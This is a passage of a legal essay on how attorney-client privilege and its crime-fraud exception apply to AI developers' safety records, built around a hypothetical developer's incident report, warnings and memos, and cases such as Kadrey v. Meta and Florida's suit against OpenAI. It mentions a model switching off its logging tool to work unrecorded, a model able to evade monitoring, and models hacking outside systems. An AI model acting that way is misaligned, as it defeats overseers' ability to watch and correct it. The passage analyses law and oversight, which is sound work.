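
The spreadsheet was closer to a safety test, as it listed prompts and a model's outputs. OpenAI said that staff and lawyers had made it together after in-house lawyers told employees to work on copyright compliance. It had no comments from a lawyer and no confidentiality label, and only two entries suggested contacting a lawyer. The judge called it a business document. Favro advises companies to label such files as privileged and add a sentence explaining why. This is sensible advice for honest claims, but companies can just as easily label documents that don't qualify for privilege.

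Companies sometimes drop privilege claims in very large numbers. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) covers a dispute in the litigation over whether social media harms children. School districts and state attorneys general said that Meta had taken more than 73,841 documents off its privilege logs and produced them months after the deadline for gathering evidence, and they planned to ask for sanctions. The figure comes from the plaintiffs, and it does not give an error rate without the total number of documents Meta logged. Nor does it prove bad faith, since lawyers who review documents in bulk tend to withhold whatever looks doubtful. But the delay alone could prevent a safety regulator from acting in time. Marlow planned to launch twelve days after its general counsel wrote the memo, and no court would sort out thousands of disputed documents in that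 time.

### Red-teaming through lawyers

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it can fail. Done properly, it leaves a long record of the attacks, the failures and the proposed fixes. Eichen and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason not to document their tests, because an opponent in a later lawsuit could use the record to show that the company knew of a flaw and did too little about it. If lawyers run the tests, the company can argue that the record is privileged.

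The recommended arrangement uses two teams. One tests the model's general performance for business purposes. The other, hired by an outside law firm, looks for legal risks, such as outputs that copy protected works or discriminate against job applicants. Its contract with the law firm states the legal purpose, and its reports tie each finding to a possible liability. The arrangement is modeled on the retailer Target's response to a theft of customer data. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its outside lawyers, and the judge in the resulting litigation protected the second. When Eichen and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on AI red-teaming itself. They thought privilege would probably apply to tests that lawyers directed in order to advise on legal compliance, but said there were "no guarantees".

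A contract alone may not be enough to protect a report from disclosure. Capital One already had an agreement with the security company Mandiant when hackers took its customers' data. The bank's law firm then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same services. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, finding that it would have commissioned a similar one even without the prospect of a lawsuit. About fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm had received copies.

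Large AI developers would have similar trouble claiming privilege over their most important tests. They routinely measure their models' hacking ability before a release, and California requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promises a hacking evaluation, the developer would have to run one whether or not its lawyers wanted the result. The developer could cite *Kellogg Brown & Root* in reply, because the contractor in that case also had to have a compliance programme. But the contractor's lawyers were investigating possible fraud, and it is harder to argue that a team counting a model's successful break-ins was helping a lawyer give advice.

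Even a successful privilege claim does not protect the facts about what the model can do. Under *Upjohn*, a regulator can ask employees even about abilities they learned of only from the privileged report. It may also be able to repeat the test, as the European Commission can. But the results depend heavily on the testers' skill and tools, so a regulator that had never seen the developer's methods might get a much lower score and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

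The arrangement can also undermine safety. Showing a privileged report to a regulator can waive the privilege, sometimes for related documents as well, so Eichen and colleagues say it is safest to disclose nothing from the tests, or as little as possible. They also advise companies to restrict the findings to employees who deal with the legal risks. If a test finds that a model can evade its monitoring, a company that follows this advice strictly may not tell the regulator or the engineers who build the next model, though both ought to know.

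### Lawyers in charge of incident reviews

Cybersecurity shows what can happen when companies take such advice seriously. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a 2023 study by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, about how companies respond to cyberattacks. Lawyers often run the whole response, mainly because their involvement may keep its findings confidential in a later lawsuit.

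Schwarcz and colleagues explain that courts look at details such as who hired, supervised and paid the security company, and whether it worked with anyone other than outside lawyers. Lawyers therefore arrange the response so that these details support a claim of privilege. According to the interviews, they often tell investigators not to recommend better defences, limit their direct contact with the client, and insist on hiring a firm that does not know the client's network. Few of the client's staff see the conclusions. Lawyers frequently refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing, and they increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report.

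Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these practices make it substantially harder for companies to learn from attacks. The interviews are good evidence that the practices exist and that fear of disclosure drives them, but weaker evidence of the damage the practices cause. They cannot show how many companies were attacked again through a weakness that a franker report would have exposed.

AI developers might behave better, since their engineers need a description of a failure to fix it in the next model. A developer could still keep its working notes brief and technical and leave the question of blame to its lawyers. The crime-fraud exception would not help against a company that had avoided writing a report, because it can only compel disclosure of existing documents.

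The study proposes protecting material from incident responses whether or not a lawyer is involved, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Companies would then have less reason to put lawyers in charge of technical work.

### Marlow's five documents

The table applies these rules to Marlow's documents, assuming that nobody at the company expected a lawsuit in May. The last column assumes that the Commission would follow its competition rules.

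| Document | US federal courts | England | EU competition rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result, 4 May | Not privileged | Not privileged | Not privileged |
| Incident report, 9 May | Not privileged if routine; probably privileged if the general counsel asked for it in order to give advice | Not privileged, even at the general counsel's request, unless the engineer was one of those assigned to get the advice | Not privileged, unless the engineer wrote it exclusively to get advice from an outside lawyer |
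| Researcher's email, 12 May | Not privileged | Not privileged | Not privileged |
| Minutes, 18 May | Only passages that reveal legal advice | Only passages that reveal legal advice | Only passages that reveal an outside lawyer's advice |
| General counsel's memo, 20 May | Privileged | Privileged | Not privileged |

Copying the general counsel on the researcher's email would not make it privileged, because the researcher wrote it to get the head of research to delay the launch. If the email had also asked whether launching would break the law, Marlow could probably, in the United States, redact that question and produce the rest.

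The incident report is the easiest document for a company to replace with a privileged one. Suppose that on 10 May the general counsel asks the engineer for a fuller account, to advise on whether Marlow must report the incident. A regulator could still demand the first report, but the second account would be more useful, because by then the engineer might have worked out why the model switched off the logging tool. In the United States it would probably be privileged under *Upjohn*. If the engineer then left the company, the best explanation of the incident might be in the general counsel's files, where the regulator could not read it unless an exception to privilege applied.

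## What counts as wrongdoing, and why a safety concern does not

A regulator would have to identify a wrong that Marlow committed or planned before it could read the general counsel's file on the 9 May incident. A crime or a fraud would qualify. Courts differ on which other wrongs qualify, but even the broadest versions of the exception do not cover a safety concern alone.

### Beyond crime and fraud

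The widest American wording of the exception comes from *In Re Sealed Case* (1982), in which Judge Wright wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. that it applies when a client uses a privileged relationship to further a "crime, fraud, or other fundamental misconduct". The case arose from a bribery investigation. According to a businessman's affidavit, the chairman of a large American company handed $200,000 to a foreign official at the businessman's house in 1974. When the IRS later asked about bribes, the chairman swore that the payment was a finder's fee. A grand jury then demanded papers of the company's former general counsel, which included a record of meetings about what the executives should tell the IRS.

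The last phrase is narrower than it sounds. When Wright applied the exception to the lawyer's papers, he confined it to misconduct at odds with the basic premises of the adversary system, and cited a case about a lawyer's improper meeting with a judge. The misconduct also had to be serious enough to justify the harm of disclosure. The other two judges agreed with the result but did not join that part of the opinion, so it is weak authority for a broader reading.

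In 1997 the same court referred to a client's intent "to further an unlawful or fraudulent act" and required that the client had carried out the act. A client who considers a fraud but drops the idea after talking to a lawyer keeps the privilege, since privilege exists partly to bring about that outcome.

The payment in the 1982 case may not have broken American law, because Congress did not ban bribes to foreign officials until 1977. Wright relied mainly on the possibility that the executives had lied to the IRS about it. Misleading an agency can be a crime even if the government loses no money, because it obstructs the agency's work. Similarly, few laws today limit which models AI developers may release, but knowingly lying to a federal agency about a model is already a crime.

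Some federal trial judges have extended the exception to intentional torts, which are deliberate civil wrongs. In *Diamond v. Stratton* (1982), a judge in New York applied it to the intentional infliction of emotional distress. State legislatures have often defined the exception more narrowly. California's Evidence Code limits it to "a crime or a fraud", and Florida's to what the client "knew was a crime or fraud".

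Regulatory breaches are harder to classify. Wright counted illegal corporate campaign contributions among the possible violations, but those were also crimes. A breach that carries only a civil penalty might be an "unlawful act" in Washington, but under California's wording it would have to amount to a fraud.

English judges use the vaguer word "iniquity". Gatehouse Chambers (2024) equates it with all fraud, civil or criminal, which is a little too narrow. In *Al Sadeq v Dechert*, the claimant accused the law firm Dechert of complicity in his mistreatment in detention, which Dechert denied. The iniquities in that case included inhuman or degrading treatment and the denial of a lawyer, according to Fountain Court Chambers.

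Travers Smith's phrase "underhand conduct" also fits *Barclays Bank v Eustice* (1995). A farmer had transferred assets to his family cheaply, apparently to keep the assets from his bank, and the Court of Appeal let the bank see the legal advice on the transfers.

But English law limits the exception too. In *Crescent Farm v Sterling Offices* (1972), the High Court refused to apply it to the tort of inducing a breach of contract. People must be free to ask a lawyer whether a plan would make them liable, and the judge saw that they could not do so safely if every civil wrong removed the privilege.

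The same reasoning excludes negligence. Nearly every lawsuit over an accident alleges negligence, so if it counted, a company that had asked its lawyers whether its precautions were adequate could lose privilege whenever somebody got hurt.

An honest mistake is also outside the exception, because it is not fraud. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors it had the right to use steam power. They believed the official consent it still needed was a formality, but the authorities refused it. The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true, but not if the speaker honestly believes it, even on poor grounds.

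### Six situations on a scale

The table lists conduct from least to most serious. The last column covers only whether the conduct is the kind of wrong the existing exception requires. A regulator would still have to connect that wrong to the lawyers' work.

| Situation | What happens at Marlow | Enough for the exception? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's worry | On 12 May the researcher writes that the monitoring will miss bad behaviour. | No |
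| A dispute over release | On 18 May the executives reject an eight-week delay. | No |
| Release despite a known and disclosed risk | Marlow launches on 1 June and publishes the hacking score of 31 in 200. | No, unless a law makes the release itself a crime |
| Departure from the published safety framework | The framework promises a two-week trial of the monitoring. Marlow stops after three days. | Usually not |
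| A misleading safety statement | Marlow tells customers and a regulator that its monitoring has never missed a case of misbehaviour. | Yes, if those responsible knew this was false or did not care |
| Concealment of a reportable incident | Marlow concludes that it must report the 9 May incident, then rewrites the record to make it look like a planned test. | Yes |

Several of these situations resemble ones alleged in Florida's lawsuit of 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) takes much of its account of events inside the company from press reports, and no court has yet decided whether that account is true.

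It says that Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very capable future models, emailed the board that OpenAI was putting products and revenue first and safety third. The email might help a case against the people who set those priorities, but Leike did nothing wrong by sending it, and neither did Marlow's researcher.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI moved the 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a competing release from Google, that it cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If this is accurate, OpenAI's decision was more hurried than Marlow's, but a company may overrule its own experts unless a law forbids it. If overruling them counted as wrongdoing, any employee could put the company's privilege at risk just by objecting to a launch.

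A company that publishes a risk before release is in an even better position. Florida argues that OpenAI knew of the danger because OpenAI warned in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, that the model might give advice on committing crimes. That warning also makes it hard to argue that OpenAI hid the danger. Publishing a risk does not settle every claim, because a bystander whom a user attacks has probably never read a technical report. The bystander might sue for negligence or over a defective product, and neither claim requires a crime or a fraud.

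OpenAI had also published a Preparedness Framework, a plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks. According to the complaint, employees were dismayed that the company treated it as an afterthought before the GPT-4o launch. In 2024 the framework was a voluntary promise. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but the penalty for violations is civil, so cutting a test short is not by itself a crime or a fraud. It would be different if Marlow had published its promise of a two-week trial with no intention of keeping it, or had told customers that the full trial took place.

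The difficulty with a misleading statement is deciding who knew what. Suppose a marketing employee at Marlow who has never heard of the 9 May incident writes that the monitoring has never missed a case. If the head of research approves the sentence after reading the incident report, Marlow has probably committed a fraud. If nobody who approved it knew of the incident, the statement looks like an honest error, even though an engineer at Marlow could have corrected it. American courts disagree about when they may combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge.

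Concealment is the clearest case of wrongdoing, but a failure to disclose is not enough on its own. In *In re Spalding Sports Worldwide* (2000), an opponent accused a golf ball maker of failing to tell the patent office about an earlier ball. The appeals court refused to apply the exception without evidence that the company had meant to deceive the office.

If the general counsel's memo honestly concludes that Marlow need not report the 9 May incident, and the company follows that advice, it has concealed nothing, even if a court later disagrees. A company also can't conceal an incident it doesn't know about. In September 2026, Florida asked for an emergency order against OpenAI, citing cases in which the company's models had hacked outside systems, sometimes without its knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Those cases may show poor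 supervision, but they are not concealment unless OpenAI found out and hid them.

Rewriting the record, by contrast, shows an intent to deceive. Judges take the destruction of evidence just as seriously. The D.C. Circuit's *In Re Sealed Case* (1985) concerned Synanon, a drug rehabilitation group. One judge found that Synanon had destroyed evidence relevant to its lawsuit and dismissed the case. A second judge treated those findings as proof of a fraud on the courts.

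Failing to disclose information can also be fraud when there is a legal duty to report it. In England, a person commits fraud by dishonestly withholding information from someone they have a legal duty to give it to, if they aim to make a gain or cause a loss. A developer that hid a reportable incident to launch on time would clearly be seeking a gain.

### Why a concern is not yet a wrong

Crime-fraud cases start with a client who is up to something. Most safety communications start with an employee who is worried about something, and this is the main reason why the exception is an awkward model for them. The argument has four premises:

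1. The exception applies only when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit or hide a wrong.
2. A safety concern is a belief that a model might cause harm. People often hold such beliefs in good faith, and they are often mistaken.
3. Forming such a belief, writing it down and passing it on wrongs nobody.
4. If a recorded concern were enough to remove a company's protection, the companies that looked hardest for risks would lose the most.

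The existing exception therefore does not apply to a company's legal files just because its staff were worried. A new rule that did apply on that basis would affect companies that look hard for risks, which is a separate reason for a legislature not to write one.

Suppose Marlow's staff record 40 concerns before the launch, of which 36 turn out to be unfounded, while a careless rival records two. A rule that treated concerns as wrongdoing would expose 40 of Marlow's discussions to disclosure and two of the rival's, though the rival's model might well be more dangerous. The rival could also reduce its exposure by looking even less for problems.

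This argument protects developers less than they might like. A regulator doesn't punish anyone by reading a document, and tax inspectors routinely read the accounts of honest companies. A legislature could require developers to disclose every safety concern without accusing anyone, much as ordinary subpoenas already reach the researcher's email. But it should not treat the concern as the misconduct that justifies the demand.

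A good reply to the third premise is that a company that learns of a serious danger and does nothing may be culpable, and describing the warning as somebody's opinion doesn't excuse it. Executives of the Peanut Corporation of America went to prison after the company shipped products that had tested positive for salmonella. Florida makes a similar argument in its gross negligence claim, accusing OpenAI of ignoring precautions that its own scientists had urged.

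Knowledge and inaction together can be a wrong, as the reply says, but a warning does not always amount to knowledge. Inaction is culpable only if the danger is real and someone with the power to act knew enough to see that ignoring it was unreasonable. The peanut executives had laboratory results, the law forbade selling contaminated food, and the company had also sent customers false test certificates. Marlow's executives had one researcher's prediction about monitoring, a test score and an incident that hurt nobody, and SB 53 does not forbid releasing a model with a given hacking score.

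If Marlow's launch led to a serious attack, a court might well find the decision to launch negligent. The wrong would then be the executives' decision, and the email would be evidence of what they knew when they made it. The court would also have to allow for hindsight, because a concern that came true is easy to pick out afterwards but may have been hard to tell from the other 39 in May.

Even a finding of gross negligence would rarely trigger the crime-fraud exception. Extreme carelessness can be a crime, as with gross negligence manslaughter in England, but a client who is merely careless usually has no criminal aim that a lawyer could help with. The exception could apply if a company asked its lawyers how to keep selling a product it knew to be criminally dangerous.

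### When a public claim contradicts an internal belief

Under a law against misleading safety statements, outsiders can compare a company's private beliefs with its public claims. If Marlow says nothing in public about its monitoring, the researcher's email is one side of an internal debate. If Marlow advertises the monitoring as reliable, the email and the incident report become evidence that the company knew it wasn't. The company may then have broken the law, even though the researcher did nothing wrong by raising the concern.

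Ordinary fraud and consumer protection law applies, and SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption matters because someone at a large company nearly always disagrees with its official position. If Marlow's executives read the email, asked a second team to test the monitoring and got reassuring results, they could honestly praise the monitoring even if the researcher remained unconvinced. A regulator should ask what the people behind a statement knew, not just whether a colleague disagreed.

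Florida's complaint alleges a gap of this sort. It accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing while OpenAI undermined safety for profit. The complaint makes specific allegations about what happened in private, such as the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o, but the public statements it quotes are mostly less specific. It would be hard to prove that OpenAI lied when it called safety "core to our mission", because a company can believe that about itself on very little evidence. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is easier to test.

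The state may not have to prove that OpenAI lied. Under Florida's deceptive practices law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. The court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Only one of the state's ten claims is for fraud, and even in that claim the state alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers.

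The words "should have known" describe negligence, but Florida's exception to privilege requires that the client "knew" of the crime or fraud. The state could therefore win most of its case without showing the kind of wrongdoing that would give it access to OpenAI's legal files. Florida might prove actual knowledge, but it would need better evidence than it had in June. In the complaint, the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes they are true but can't vouch for them first-hand.

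One allegation does involve lawyers. According to the complaint, Altman told OpenAI's president in 2023 that a new model did not need a safety review, citing legal advice. The general counsel reportedly said he was "confused" about where Altman had got that impression. If the lawyers never gave such advice, there is no advice for privilege to protect. If they did, an honest opinion that the model needed no review would not be fraud, even if it was convenient. To use the exception, Florida would need evidence that somebody sought the lawyers' help in misleading the board or the public.

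*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". The complaint itself mostly describes warnings that executives heard and overruled, which is a weaker accusation. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

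A federal judge has since sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state asked on 28 September for a temporary ban on building new models without independent guardrails.

### Could a legislature widen the exception at will?

If new disclosure laws create new wrongs, a legislature might seem able to widen the exception whenever it likes. It could criminalize releasing a model over a safety researcher's written objection. The minutes of 18 May would then record the planning of a crime, and any legal advice that helped with the launch would lose its protection.

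This is correct as a description of what legislatures can do. Congress did something similar when it banned foreign bribery in 1977. From then on, a company that asked its lawyers to help disguise a bribe to a foreign official was furthering an American crime, even though Congress had not changed the law of privilege. The exception relies on other laws to define wrongdoing, so its scope changes when those laws change.

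But a legislature that wants to read lawyers' advice can override privilege in clear words, without inventing a crime. Creating a crime would give it less access, since a judge would still have to find evidence of that crime and connect it to the advice. In Europe, human rights law limits both methods. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Michaud v France* (2012) that exchanges between lawyers and clients deserve strengthened protection, though it let France require lawyers to report suspected money laundering in some kinds of work.

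The more serious risk is that a legislature chooses a bad offence. Wright thought judges should make exceptions to privilege only where the abuse is reasonably clear and honest clients would not lose confidence as a result. Lawmakers could apply the same test to a new offence. A ban on knowingly false safety statements passes, because a developer can comply by telling the truth, however many worried emails its staff have written. If the law instead banned releasing a model over a written objection, the easiest way to comply would be to make sure that nobody objects in writing, so that ban fails the test.

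## The link required between the communication and the wrongdoing

American courts apply the exception only to communications "in furtherance" of the wrong, meaning those that helped the client commit or conceal it. A document that merely mentions the wrong stays privileged, even if it would prove the case. So if a regulator can show that Marlow rewrote the record of the 9 May incident to make it look like a planned test, the regulator still can't read the general counsel's whole file on the incident.

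### Two settlements hidden from a company

In 2018 a former employee of a listed American company accused its chief executive of sexual assault, and he agreed to pay her $7.5 million for her silence. In 2022 he promised another woman $3 million on similar terms. An outside lawyer negotiated both agreements, and the chief executive signed them for the company as well as for himself. He had told the auditors that the company's legal department reviewed all significant contracts, but the department did not see these agreements until the board began an investigation. The lawyer's firm kept them in its own files. The lawyer also told the chief executive to send a signed agreement by text message, not email, so that the company would not find out.

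The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires the government to show probable cause, a fairly low standard of proof, for two things. The communication must itself have furthered a crime or fraud, and the client must have intended it in some way to facilitate or conceal the crime. The court applied this test in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas Dated September 13, 2023* (2025), where the suspected federal crime was wilfully evading a listed company's accounting controls. A grand jury demanded a lawyer's papers, and the law firm withheld 208 documents. The trial judge held that the exception covered all but two of those still in dispute, and the Second Circuit upheld the order.

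Most of the lawyer's work was ordinary drafting and negotiation, but it met the test because the purpose of the whole job was secrecy. The trial judge reasoned that every edit to the drafts helped keep the company "in the dark", and the Second Circuit agreed.

The intent requirement protects honest requests for advice that somebody later misuses. SB 53's category for deceptive models excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out, so calling the 9 May incident a planned test might take it outside the reporting duty. Suppose the general counsel's memo of 20 May explains this, and a manager reads it two days later and relabels the incident. The memo helped with the concealment, but it stays privileged if the people who requested it wanted an honest answer. It loses that privilege if the head of research requested it to find out how to word a false record.

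An AI developer that sought legal advice to further a crime or fraud would lose privilege even if its general counsel suspected nothing, like the solicitor whom Cox and Railton deceived, because the exception depends on the client's purpose. This matters at an AI developer because its lawyers depend on engineers to tell them what a model did and may have no way of checking.

The Second Circuit has left open whether an innocent company loses its privilege when it shares a lawyer with another company that meant to deceive someone. A developer and a business partner might share a lawyer after an incident that involved them both.

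### *Kadrey v. Meta* and advice that came too late

The rulings on how this test applies to AI developers come from copyright lawsuits, not safety cases. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta for training its models on pirated books. Meta had obtained books by torrenting, a kind of file sharing in which people who download a file often also upload parts of it to others, which is called seeding. The plaintiffs said that the seeding was criminal copyright infringement and sought the legal advice Meta had received about it. Meta replied in a brief that taking advice on hard legal questions "shows conscientiousness, not criminality".

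In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chhabria accepted on 4 February 2025 that the exception could apply to the alleged seeding and ordered Meta to give him the disputed documents to read in private. Ruling at a hearing about three weeks later, he said he had read everything and "did not see any evidence of Meta using its lawyers to facilitate a crime" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Meta win*, 2025).

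Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta again averts loss of attorney-client privilege on Kadrey's asserted crime-fraud* puts the number of documents at 50 and reports that the judge found no crime or fraud. But he said only that Meta's lawyers had not helped it break the law, and left open whether Meta had done so.

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a group of authors, tried again with a single document, dated 27 June 2024. They said that Meta had distributed more than 40 terabytes of pirated material that year while torrenting from Anna's Archive, another pirate library, but that the torrenting had ended before Meta created the document. Magistrate Judge Hixson of the Northern District of California rejected their argument because of that timing. Under the rule that binds federal courts in California, the client must be planning or carrying out the scheme when it seeks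 the advice, and the communication must further illegality that is intended or still going on. The plaintiffs cited no case that applied the exception to a document created after the crime was complete, and they did not argue that this crime was continuing.

Meta did have to reveal some entries by an employee who was not a lawyer. The entries showed him carrying out a compliance policy, so they had never been privileged.

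### OpenAI's deletion of Books1 and Books2

The OpenAI dispute concerned legal advice about deleting pirated books. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded copies from Library Genesis. The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. The plaintiffs wanted to know what the lawyers had said about the deletion. They argued that the exception applied because the original download was a crime and because OpenAI had destroyed evidence while facing "substantial legal uncertainty" about what it had done.

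Magistrate Judge Wang read a sample of the documents in private and rejected both arguments in November 2025. The first failed because nobody could have discussed deleting the datasets until after the download. The second did not have that problem, since advice about a deletion normally comes before it, but it failed for lack of evidence. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the plaintiffs had not shown that anyone meant the communications to conceal misconduct. A company that worries about the legality of its data has honest reasons to delete it, so the worry alone doesn't show an intent to destroy evidence.

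Judge Wang ordered disclosure anyway because she thought OpenAI had waived its privilege, partly by saying in court papers that it had deleted the datasets "due to non-use". Judge Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reversed her on waiver in February but upheld her refusal to apply the exception. He considered the refusal especially sound because OpenAI had recovered copies of the datasets and given them to the plaintiffs. This seems a weak reason, because OpenAI handed over the copies, which the plaintiffs call incomplete, only after being sued. That is little evidence of what it intended in 2022.

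Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Is Magistrate Judge's decision on OpenAI's waiver of attorney-client privilege* (2025) argues that Judge Wang contradicted herself by holding that the lawyers' messages from 2022 did not further the infringement but were probably evidence of whether OpenAI had infringed wilfully. These findings are compatible, because a message can be evidence of an earlier wrong without having helped anyone commit it. The article is more persuasive when it doubts the messages' value as evidence. At least two of the lawyers she mentioned joined OpenAI in 2021, so their views are weak evidence of what an employee was thinking in 2018.

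In both cases, the link depends on which wrong the accuser names. If Marlow's wrong were the incident of 9 May itself, no later advice could further it, since the model worked unrecorded for only six hours. But a false record or a false report to the state would be a new wrong, and advice that Marlow sought on 20 May could further a deception it carried out on 22 May. If there was a cover-up, a safety regulator would therefore do better to investigate that than the incident itself.

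### *Al Sadeq* and documents that reveal a wrong

English law has no strict rule about timing. Karam Al Sadeq, a Jordanian lawyer, had been deputy chief executive of an investment authority in Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates. According to Lord Justice Popplewell's judgment in *Karam Salah Al Din Awni Al Sadeq v Dechert LLP* (2024), the emirate hired the law firm Dechert in 2013 to investigate suspected fraud by the authority's former chairman. Al Sadeq was arrested in Dubai in September 2014, and the emirate has detained him ever since. Its courts convicted him of fraud in trials that he calls politically motivated.

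When Al Sadeq sued Dechert, he asked for documents that his unlawful detention had generated or that reported on it. The High Court refused, holding that the exception covered only documents whose purpose was to further the iniquity, and that a report on a prisoner's conditions need not have that purpose.

The Court of Appeal reversed this part of the decision. It held that privilege does not cover documents that came into existence "as part of or in furtherance of the iniquity", and that "part of" includes documents that report on or reveal the conduct. Red Lion Chambers' *Al Sadeq v Dechert* (2024) explains that the court rejected the alternative phrase "in the course of the iniquity" because it would have set an arbitrary time limit. The exception can cover documents written to prepare for the wrongdoing as well as documents written about it afterwards.

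The court also rejected a much wider test that Al Sadeq proposed. He wanted the exception to cover almost any document that would not exist without the iniquity, apart from genuine requests for advice about past conduct. The court thought this connection was too remote.

A report on wrongdoing loses protection in England only if the client has also abused the relationship with the lawyer. Lord Justice Popplewell illustrated this with a document about the unlawful conditions of Al Sadeq's detention, according to Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Decision On Litigation Privilege For Non-Parties* (2024). If the law firm Dechert had received the information incidentally through its work for its client, the emirate, the client would have used the firm as an innocent tool of its iniquity, and the document would not be privileged. If the client had sent the same information to ask whether the detention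 was lawful, the document would be privileged.

As in America, the lawyers' innocence makes no difference. Twenty Essex, a set of barristers' chambers, notes that Al Sadeq did not allege, for this part of the case, that Dechert had been involved in the three iniquities. The court ordered Dechert to review its documents again under the correct test, but could not tell whether the firm had wrongly withheld any.

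In *Al Sadeq v Dechert LLP and others* (2024), Oppenheimer and Paul concede that it can be hard to tell an abuse of the lawyer-client relationship from an ordinary request for advice. They represented Al Sadeq, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. They advise lawyers who run investigations to distinguish firmly between examining past conduct and getting caught up in ongoing iniquity, and to ask whether the client has an ulterior motive.

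At Marlow, that distinction would decide whether a regulator in London could read a lawyer's note describing how the company had rewritten the incident record. If the executives had confessed to outside lawyers and asked what to do next, the note would stay privileged. But if they had hired the lawyers to write a reassuring review for the regulator, and the lawyers had come across the original record while writing it, the note would probably not be privileged. Even though the rewriting was over, the note would reveal a deception that the executives were using the lawyers to maintain.

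The English rule might not have helped the plaintiffs against OpenAI. Under it, they could have overcome the objection that the lawyers' messages came after the download, but they would still have needed to show that OpenAI was abusing its relationship with its lawyers when it discussed the deletion. Judge Wang found no adequate basis for believing anything of the kind.

### Warnings oppose the harm

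The document a safety regulator most wants is often a warning, which is written to stop something from happening. The link test therefore fits safety records poorly, even when a company has done wrong. A message urging a company not to launch does not further the launch, nor does a message urging it to report an incident further the concealment of that incident.

Suppose Marlow's researcher had sent the 12 May email to the general counsel, asking whether the company could lawfully launch with monitoring that would miss a model working unrecorded. In an American court, the email would probably be privileged. Suppose also that a week later an executive had asked the same lawyer to help describe the incident so that the state would not ask for the logs. Once the regulator had evidence of the deception, it could get the executive's message but not the researcher's.

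This is a good result for a prosecutor, because the executive's message is the better proof of dishonesty. That message is much less useful to a safety regulator, who wants to know which kinds of behaviour the monitoring misses and whether the next model has the same problem. Only the researcher's email contains that information.

Lawyers could fairly answer that the test works as intended. An employee who asks a lawyer whether a launch is lawful is using privilege properly, and the regulator can still question the researcher about the monitoring. This is a sound defence of the existing exception, which only has to deal with the fairly small number of warnings that go to lawyers.

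The defence doesn't work for a new legal protection that would cover every kind of safety communication and could be overcome only by proving that a document had furthered a wrong. In the worst cases, where executives ignore a clear warning and people get hurt, the warning is often the best evidence that the executives were at fault. The protection would keep it secret because its author had tried to prevent the harm.

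A warning might further a wrong if Marlow's executives told staff to send every safety concern to the general counsel to keep those concerns out of a report the law required. The researcher would be writing in good faith, but the privilege belongs to the company, and the company would be using its lawyers to deceive the state. The Second Circuit's reasoning about routine edits partly supports this argument, because innocuous documents lost protection when the whole arrangement served concealment. But a regulator would need good evidence of the executives' purpose, since companies also have lawful reasons for sending concerns to a lawyer.

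### Would a relevance test leave any privilege?

A legislature that wanted the warnings might drop the link test and ask only whether a document is relevant to the wrongdoing. An American trial judge applied roughly this test when he ordered two companies to give a grand jury their lawyers' papers because the documents, read together, had "the real potential of being relevant evidence" of a crime. The Second Circuit reversed the order in *In Re Richard Roe, Inc., and John Doe, Inc.* (1995). Judge Winter wrote for the court that such a test would make privilege "virtually worthless", because a client could not safely tell a lawyer anything that might support a finding of guilt.

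A different trial judge then found that 175 of the documents met the proper test. The government argued that the companies had furthered a fraud by defending a civil lawsuit. The Second Circuit reversed again in *In re Richard Roe, Inc.* (1999), because on that theory every document prepared for the defence would fall within the exception. The government had to show that the defence, or some aspect of it, had little or no basis and that the companies were pursuing it substantially to further the crime. The lawyers had been pessimistic about parts of the case, but the court found their remarks typical of any defence file. Likewise, an AI developer's lawyers could predict that the developer would lose a lawsuit over a launch without helping it do anything wrong.

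The table compares the two tests on the assumption that Marlow rewrote the incident record on 22 May and, for the sake of comparison, that all five of its original documents are privileged.

| Document | Did it further the concealment? | Is it relevant to the concealment? |
|---|---|---|
| Test result, 4 May | No | Probably, because a bad score gave Marlow a reason to avoid scrutiny |
| Incident report, 9 May | No, because it recorded the incident honestly; the rewritten version did | Yes |
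| Researcher's email, 12 May | No | Yes, because it shows what the head of research knew |
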